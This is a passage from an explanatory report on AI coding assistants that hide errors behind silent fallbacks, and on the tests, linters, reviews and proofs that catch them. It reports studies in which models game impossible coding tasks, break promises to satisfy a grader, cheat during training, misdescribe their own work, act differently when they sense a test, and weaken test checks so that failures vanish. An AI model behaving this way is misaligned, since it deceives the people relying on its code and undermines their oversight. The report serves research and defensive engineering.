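The result is a difference in *log-odds*. In an invented example, a model writes defensive code 80% of the time when the grader favours it and users don't, and 50% of the time when the preferences are reversed. The odds are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the difference is ln 4 − ln 1, or about 1.4. A positive value means the model follows the grader's preference over users', and zero means swapping the preferences doesn't change how often it writes defensive code.

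Højmark and colleagues applied this to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over the three styles and 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the early and late snapshots, whether the opposing authority was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps between those other authorities changed much less, so the late snapshot had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

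The researchers also tested a conflict between honesty and finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then was given a task it could complete only with that tool. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time, about as often as before it had read any documents. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time. The figures for the early snapshot were 40% and 24%.

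A heavily trained model that picked up the idea that graders like fallbacks might write them even for users who want errors reported. The study doesn't show that real graders like fallbacks, because the preferences were fictional. Its main trend also averages results for error handling with results for quotation marks and lists. The rise was smaller and less certain on the set of tasks closest to ordinary agent work. The o3 snapshots are also old and were never products.

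Anthropic found that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, mentioned a grader in most of its long agentic coding attempts at the start of reinforcement learning, even though the instructions didn't mention one. The rate stayed fairly constant as training went on, and Anthropic doesn't think most of these cases involved gaming the grader.

### Human examples and missing information

Models learn to program from huge amounts of human code, which includes plenty of failure masking, so they have very likely learned some of it. Yuan and colleagues found empty error handlers in widely used systems, and OpenMV's tutorial turns unreadable input into a zero. *CATCHALL* (Tao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that developers often misunderstand exception handling or get it wrong.

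Still, imitation is an inference from what the training data contains, and it probably isn't the whole explanation. GPT-4 also learned from human code, but it didn't hide the missing column in Twiss's test as GPT-5 did. This suggests that something in later training contributes, although one task is weak evidence. A better experiment would give a model tasks in which something fails, before and after its reinforcement learning, and count the masked errors each time. If the model already masked errors before reinforcement learning, imitation would be the more likely cause.

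An assistant often works without the hazard analysis. This missing information explains why an assistant chooses the wrong fallback better than it explains why the assistant writes one at all, because passing an error up to the calling code takes much less knowledge of the system than inventing a substitute value.

### Impossible coding tasks

AI companies have measured a closely related behavior by giving models coding tasks they can't properly complete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tasks with a hidden obstacle, such as a bug in a test or a missing dependency. The model should report the obstacle, and an automatic classifier counted how often it instead wrote code that only appeared to succeed.

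Anthropic then repeated the tasks with an added instruction to write a general solution, not to tailor answers to the tests, and to speak up if the task was infeasible or a test was wrong. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of a later Anthropic system card, reports results for two newer models on impossible coding problems, with and without a similar instruction.

| Model | Gamed the task, no instruction | Gamed the task, with instruction |
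|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Anthropic originally published a figure of 5% for Opus 4, then corrected it to 19%. The newer models may have faced different problems, so comparing the two figures in the same row is safer than comparing models.

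The instruction cut the rate by 86% for Sonnet 4 and by 63% for Opus 4, but only by 17% for Opus 4.6, a later model. It did not usefully reduce the rate for Sonnet 3.7. *Reward Hacking* reports that in a separate set of impossible tasks, which involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 took shortcuts more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). A team that finds wording that works therefore has to retest it when the vendor replaces the model.

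Training has reduced these shortcuts as well. Between Sonnet 3.7 and the two Claude 4 models, Anthropic monitored training more closely, fixed tasks that were easy to game and made the reward more robust. Across its evaluations, answers written to fit the tests fell by an average of 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. This is the best reason to think that training could also reduce failure masking, although Anthropic made several changes at once and did not measure error handling.

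The September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic lists impossible tasks among the possible blind spots of its automated behavioural audit, and thinks many more scenarios should include them. The card does report on cheating during training, which it defines as seeking answers or hidden tests from outside the task. Mythos 5.1 earned a reward this way in about 0.06% of attempts at a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Unsuccessful tries at cheating were far more common. On the tasks that the most recent models shared, a classifier flagged an attempt to cheat in roughly 20% to 28% of cases for every model, with Mythos 5.1 the lowest.

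Anthropic also counted clear cases in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On shared tasks, the rate was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6. An honest final report would help a developer find a fallback if it mentions the fallback.

### Models that recognise a test

Early results for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, are better still but harder to interpret. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that describes its findings as very tentative, reports that the model cheated in about 10% of runs on a new benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best. But on one task, Fable 5.2's rate dropped from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice also found cases where Fable 5.2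 misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they sense they are being tested. Its review linked this sense to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes what the model does.

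A model could therefore report errors faithfully in an obvious test but mask more of them in ordinary work. A pump maker that wants to know how an assistant handles a lost sensor should test it with a normal-looking task in the company's own code.

### Telling the assistant not to mask errors

OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, a guide to one of its older coding models, includes a recommended prompt that prohibits several forms of masking. Under its rule, the model should not add broad catches, silent defaults or "success-shaped fallbacks", and should pass errors on or make them visible. It also should not return early on invalid input without logging it or notifying someone. OpenAI presumably wrote the rule because it had seen the habit. At least for this model, the rule also makes it less likely that a company's hidden instructions cause the fallbacks, a possibility Goedecke had raised.

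OpenAI gives no before-and-after figures with the rule. It tuned the prompt using internal tests of correctness, completeness, quality, tool use and "bias for action", a list that doesn't include masked errors. The closest measurement comes from Anthropic's impossible tasks, but they tested a different instruction and a different habit. Goedecke passes on a tip that repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times "supposedly" works.

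A team could measure the rule's effect by giving an assistant the same tasks with and without it and making something fail in each one. Engineers who don't know which version they are reading would then count the handlers that hide the failure. If the rule cut the rate from 20% to 10%, the team would need about 200 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Other parts of the same prompt may work against the rule. OpenAI tells the model to deliver working code, to make "reasonable assumptions" when details are missing, and not to end with questions unless it is truly blocked. An assistant that doesn't know what the pump should do without its flow sensor could assume that the last reading is good enough, and log the timeout so that the default isn't entirely silent. A team writing safety-critical code would want to tell the assistant that it is blocked if nobody has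 specified how the code should respond to a failure. Anthropic explicitly invited the model to report an infeasible task, which may be partly why its instruction worked.

Codex also reads instructions from files named AGENTS.md in a project's folders, and OpenAI says it has trained the model to follow them closely. A pump maker could include the instruction "if the flow sensor fails, sound the alarm and start fixed-rate mode; never reuse the last reading". But the files have a size cap, so a complete hazard analysis may not fit. And Codex loads them only from the project's top folder down to the folder where it is working, so an agent started at the top would not automatically receive a file stored with the sensor code.

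### Supplying the missing context

CatchAll, the system that Tao and colleagues built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives a model more information before it writes a handler. It first traces the calls around a piece of code through the project's other files. It then uses a table compiled from real projects to look up which exceptions those calls tend to raise, and the model predicts the most likely types. Finally, CatchAll finds handlers that developers wrote in similar situations, extracts a common pattern, and has the model adapt it to the code.

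To test this, Tao and colleagues collected about 120,000 exception-handling blocks from 3,200 open-source Android projects. They also used four projects whose own tests could run the generated handlers. They ran CatchAll with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and compared it with six other methods.

| Measure | Best other method | CatchAll |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference code (CodeBLEU, from 0 to 1) | 0.27 | 0.31 |
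| Correct prediction of what the handler should do | 48.0% | 60.1% |
| First attempts that passed the project's tests | 25% | 29% |

More context improved results on every measure, which suggests that missing information is part of the problem. Even with more context, 71% of first attempts failed the tests, though newer models might do better.

A higher score here doesn't mean less masking either. In an example from the WordPress app, Tao and colleagues criticise another method for a "naive rethrow" (its handler passed the exception on to the calling code) and prefer a fallback. That makes sense for someone writing a blog post on a phone, who doesn't want the app to crash, but in the infusion pump, passing the exception on is how the error reaches the code that sounds the alarm. CatchAll also learns its patterns from existing handlers, so it can reproduce their flaws. It collects context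 only from source code, so a pump maker would still have to supply the hazard analysis.

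## Whether analysis and testing find masked failures

Training and instructions may make masking rarer, but a team can't count on them to eliminate it, so the team also has to look for masked failures in the code. Some forms are easy to find, but others get past most of the usual checks.

| Method | Broad catches, swallowed errors, ignored return codes | Plausible defaults, silent fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
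| Static analysis | Finds many of them | Can't tell a safe substitute from a dangerous one |
| Ordinary tests | Miss them unless something fails during the test | May accept the substitute as correct |
| Structural coverage | Shows handlers that no test ran, but an ignored code has no handler | Shows handlers that no test ran |
| Fault injection | Finds them for the errors that testers force | Finds them if the test also checks for a report |
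| Review | Finds them if someone reads the handler | Finds them if the reviewer also knows the hazards |
| Proof that code can't crash | Doesn't find them | Doesn't find them |

### Empty handlers and broad catches

Static analysers detect masking best when it follows a recognisable pattern. After studying distributed systems, Yuan and colleagues built Aspirator, a checker that looks for three such patterns: a handler that is empty or only logs the error, a handler with a "TODO" or "FIXME" comment, and a broad catch that shuts the program down. In a compiled Java program, Aspirator finds each instruction that can raise an exception and compares its handler with these patterns.

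An empty handler can be correct. For example, a program might try to set a variable, ignore any exception, and then check on the next line whether the variable is still empty. Aspirator gives no warning in that case. Yuan and colleagues also set it to ignore errors from missing files and errors during shutdown or clean-up, which seldom matter.

Yuan and colleagues ran Aspirator on nine systems with a total of 36,745 handlers. It found 121 bugs that could lead to a failure and 379 cases of bad practice, and raised 115 false alarms. Most of these systems already used an analyser with over 400 rules, which had missed the problems. Developers confirmed or fixed 143 of the 171 cases reported to them and rejected 17. One developer complained, "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception". Yuan and colleagues estimate that fixing what Aspirator flags would have prevented a third of the catastrophic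 failures they had studied in the four Java systems.

Current linters, which check source code for suspect patterns, have similar rules. Ruff, a linter for Python, flags broad catches under rule BLE001 and handlers containing only `pass` under S110. Pylint also warns about broad catches, and Clang-Tidy flags empty `catch` blocks in C++. C++ programmers can also mark a function `nodiscard`, which makes the compiler warn about any caller that ignores its return code.

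BLE001 does not flag a broad catch that logs the exception with its traceback, whereas Aspirator treats logging alone as ignoring the error. By default, S110 checks only handlers that catch everything, so it misses `except SensorTimeout: pass`.

None of these tools can check whether a substitute value is safe, so they would all miss the infusion pump handler that catches only `SensorTimeout` and reuses the last reading. A team could write its own rule to flag every handler that supplies a value without raising an error or sounding an alarm. Many of the warnings would be false, but they would give an engineer a list of substitute values to compare with the hazard analysis.

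### Tests that pass because of the masking

A test of the normal case can't detect masking, because there is no failure to mask. If something does go wrong during a test, masking can let the test pass when it should fail.

In *BreakGuard*, Raj, Baudry and Costa (2026) had three language models write tests to detect when a new version of a library breaks a program that uses it. The best setup detected 27 of 89 real cases. Across all setups, 3,566 tests detected a break, but only 25 did so by checking a value. Nearly all the others failed because the program hit a runtime error, and masking hides such errors.

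The researchers also read 80 tests that had loaded the broken part of a library and still passed. In 37 of them, a silent fallback hid the break. In one example, an update to SLF4J, which many Java programs use to write their logs, stopped it from recognising a program's existing logging setup, so it switched to a substitute that discards every message. The test called the logging function, got no error and passed. If a program's error handlers only write to the log, an update like this leaves no record of any error they handle.

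In another 32 tests, the model had wrapped the call in its own error handler or had missed the broken code. Raj and colleagues found that models often wrap calls this way in tests, and suggest telling a model to let unexpected exceptions fail the test. They used older models, including GPT-4o, so current ones may do better.

Structural coverage at least shows which handlers no test has run, but it can't show that a handler responded correctly, as the example of the pump's handler for a lost sensor illustrates.

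Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, measured how often tests detect a bad handler. Four models wrote tests for 895 complex Java functions from public code. The researchers then used *mutation testing*, in which they deliberately damaged the functions and checked whether the tests detected the damage. Emptying a `catch` block often creates a swallowed error, and the tests detected only 10% of these changes. They detected only 47.5% of the changes that removed a `throw` statement, which are much like the deleted dose limit in the earlier example.

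Some of the emptied blocks may have only written a log message, which few tests would check, so the 10% may understate the tests' quality. PIT, a standard mutation tool, gave a higher score of 44.5% for `catch` blocks, but it could alter fewer than half of them. More guidance helped only slightly, with GPT-5.4 scoring 11% when it planned its tests first and 13% when it also saw which of PIT's changes its tests had missed.

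The models wrote the tests in this study, but probably few of the functions. Shi and colleagues treated each original function as correct, so they did not measure how often tests copy a mistake from the code.

### Illustration: forcing a flow meter to fail

*Fault injection* finds more, because the tester causes the error instead of waiting for one. This invented function sets how fast a water plant adds chlorine:

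```python
def chlorine_rate(meter, alarm):
    try:
        flow = meter.read()        # litres per second
    except MeterError:
        flow = 500
    return 2 * flow                # milligrams of chlorine per second
```

Suppose the hazard analysis lets the plant assume its usual flow of 500 litres per second for a short time after the meter fails, provided that an alarm alerts the operator. The default value is therefore acceptable, but the function never uses `alarm`. A tester could find this as follows:

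1. List the ways in which the meter can fail. It might not answer, send a garbled message or keep sending an old value.
2. Replace the meter with a stand-in that fails on command.
3. Run the function with one of these faults.
4. Assert that the function survived, meaning that it returned the rate the hazard analysis allows.
5. Assert that the function reported the failure, meaning that it sounded the alarm.
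6. Repeat the test with a working meter and assert that no alarm sounds. Otherwise a function that always sounds the alarm would pass.

Steps 2 to 5 look like this for a meter that does not answer:

```python
def test_lost_meter():
    meter, alarm = Mock(), Mock()
    meter.read.side_effect = MeterError("no answer")
    assert chlorine_rate(meter, alarm) == 1000    # survived
    alarm.sound.assert_called_once()              # reported
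```

`Mock` is Python's general-purpose stand-in object, and the second line of the test makes its `read` function raise an error. The code keeps running after the error, so the check for survival passes. The last line, which checks for a report, fails because the code raises no alarm, and without that line the test would pass.

To find a broad catch, the tester injects an error the handler's author would not have foreseen, such as a null pointer, and asserts that it reaches the top of the program. To find an ignored return code, the tester makes the stand-in return an error code instead of raising an exception. A meter that keeps sending an old value raises no error, so the test for it will fail until someone adds a check for frozen readings.

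Where the tester injects the fault also matters. In the infusion pump, `read_flow` itself discarded the timeout, so replacing it with a stand-in would remove the faulty handler from the test. Disconnecting the sensor, or making its driver return an error, would keep every handler in the test.

Fault injection covers only the faults that someone thinks of. Hadoop's developers already had a framework for injecting errors, but it probably missed the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. The researchers also recommend starting from each error handler and constructing a test that triggers it. This suits AI-written code, where an assistant may have added a fallback for an error that no tester thought of.

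### Research on AI and fault injection

Nobody seems to have published a study that injects faults into AI-written product code and counts how many the code masks. Researchers have mostly used AI to create the faults or the tests instead.

*LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025) uses language models to turn a car's safety requirements into test cases that specify the type, location and timing of each fault to inject. The tests run on a simulator connected to real control hardware. Engineers who choose faults by hand may cover too few or have too many to consider. Starting from the requirements narrows the choice and ties each test to something the car should do when a part fails.

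*Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compares faults written by a language model with faults from a rule-based tool in OpenStack, a cloud-computing system. The model could rewrite exception handling in ways that nobody had programmed, but its changes were not always small, representative or repeatable. Using a language model could still be a good way for a team to plant masking handlers and measure how well its own reviewers and tests find them.

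*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests whether an agent recovers when the tools it is using fail. It injects seven kinds of fault into those tools, including timeouts and empty replies. The results don't show whether the agent's code masks failures, because an agent could recover well from a timeout and still write code that hides one.

An agent that can edit fault injection tests may also weaken them. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026), a study of how models write stand-ins and the checks that go with them, found that agents often removed test failures by weakening or dropping strict checks on how components interact. The last line of the chlorine test is such a check. If an agent deleted it, the test would pass and the operator would be left without an alarm, so a person should approve any change to that line.

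The test can also come before the code. In *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), a developer writes a test that passes only if the program raises a particular error, and a model adds the missing code. In one example, the test starts a fax service twice and expects a `FaxException`. The developer therefore decides what should count as a failure instead of leaving that to the model.

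### Illustration: a monitor whose reports get lost

Many machines have monitors that detect hardware faults. Engineers rate a monitor by its *diagnostic coverage*, the share of dangerous faults it detects. The rating is useful only if other software acts on what the monitor reports.

In an invented example, dangerous faults occur at a rate of 100 per billion hours, and a monitor detects 99% of them, leaving 1 undetected. The calling code then swallows 20% of the monitor's reports.

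```
detected but swallowed:  0.20 * 99 = 19.8
never detected:                       1.0
unhandled in total:                  20.8 per billion hours
effective coverage:      100% - 20.8% = 79.2%
```

The rate of unhandled faults is about 21 times higher, yet the monitor would still score 99% in a test of its own.

ISO 26262 sets targets for a similar measure, the *single-point fault metric*: at least 90% for ASIL B, 97% for ASIL C and 99% for ASIL D. An effective coverage of 79.2% would miss all three, though the comparison is rough because the targets apply to random hardware faults, such as a worn-out memory cell. The standard treats a software bug as a *systematic* fault, sets no target rate for it and relies on the development process to prevent it. A carmaker could therefore correctly calculate 99% for its hardware while the car responds to only 79.2% of the faults.

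A better monitor would not solve the problem, because even a perfect one would provide only 80% effective coverage if the code swallowed a fifth of its reports. To keep effective coverage above 90% with the 99% monitor, the code would have to swallow fewer than about 9% of the reports.

In practice, a handler that loses 20% of reports would probably discard every report of a certain kind, perhaps all the memory faults, rather than a random selection. That makes the bug easier to find, since a tester can trigger each kind of report once and check that the machine responds.

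### Who reviews AI-written changes

A reviewer who knows the machine's hazards can recognise any form of masking. Review is also a good way to find a deleted check, because the deletion shows up in the list of changes.

Review can find masked failures only if someone reads the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which 61.4% of coding agents' pull requests had no record of human review. A medical or aviation company should have stricter rules than the average public project, so the figure is a poor estimate of how often pump code goes unread. But it suggests that many developers will accept an agent's work unread if nothing requires a review.

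Reviewers also reject many of the changes that agents propose. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a rejection rate of 46.41% for agents' proposed fixes. People reject changes for many reasons, including that they no longer need them, so this rate doesn't measure how often reviewers caught bad code. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), whose researchers inspected 717 agent pull requests by hand, concludes that outcomes alone are not enough to judge an agent's performance. Outcomes are not enough to judge the reviewers either, and none of these figures shows how often a reviewer noticed a masked error.

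Later corrections are an imperfect guide too. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites research showing that developers modify agents' code less often than people's code, though a larger share of the modifications are corrections. Fewer modifications could mean that the code is good or that nobody has noticed its faults, as one would expect with masked failures.

AI reviewers can read every handler without getting tired. Cloudflare already uses them to enforce its ban on `unwrap`, but a linter could also find that pattern. Judging a default value is more like looking for a *logic bug*, where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest methods worked best.

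Teams without elaborate tools could ask a model to list every error handler in a program and state what the operator would see when each one runs. The model would still need the hazard analysis to judge whether the substitute values are safe.

### Proofs that code cannot crash

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test tries only some of them. It used to take experts years, but AI has made it much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

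EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 small test programs exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. Engineers already used these programs to test software libraries by *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs were verified by Rocq, a proof checker, and apply to a model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on a RISC-V processor. The work took a few weeks.

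A similar proof would be valuable for a pump or a brake controller, because a memory error can corrupt almost any value in a program. But it would not show that the software reports its failures. Compare two ways of handling a lost sensor in C:

```c
if (sensor_read(&flow) != OK) { abort(); }
if (sensor_read(&flow) != OK) { flow = last_flow; }
```

If the sensor can fail, the first line can stop the program, so a proof that the program cannot crash would fail. The second line never crashes and would pass, even though this handler caused the overdose. A team that aims only for a no-crash proof therefore gives its programmers and AI assistants a reason to mask errors. If an assistant patches a bug to make the proof succeed, somebody should check whether the patch fixed the cause or just replaced the crash with a default.

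A proof can rule out masking if the property itself mentions reporting. For the pump, it might be:

```
At every step, if the sensor fails to answer,
the alarm is on before the next step begins.
```

The faulty pump violates this property. A successful proof for the repaired pump would cover every handler between the sensor and the alarm, whether an error could get lost through a broad catch, an ignored return code or a plausible default. Fault injection can only test a sample of these cases.

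Somebody still has to write such a property for each failure that matters. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying what the software should do and modelling it accurately. They work for Runtime Verification, which provides formal verification, but the pump example supports their argument. If the model assumes that the sensor always answers, the condition "if the sensor fails to answer" never applies, and even the faulty pump satisfies the property. A team can check for this mistake by deleting the alarm call and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the property or the model is wrong.
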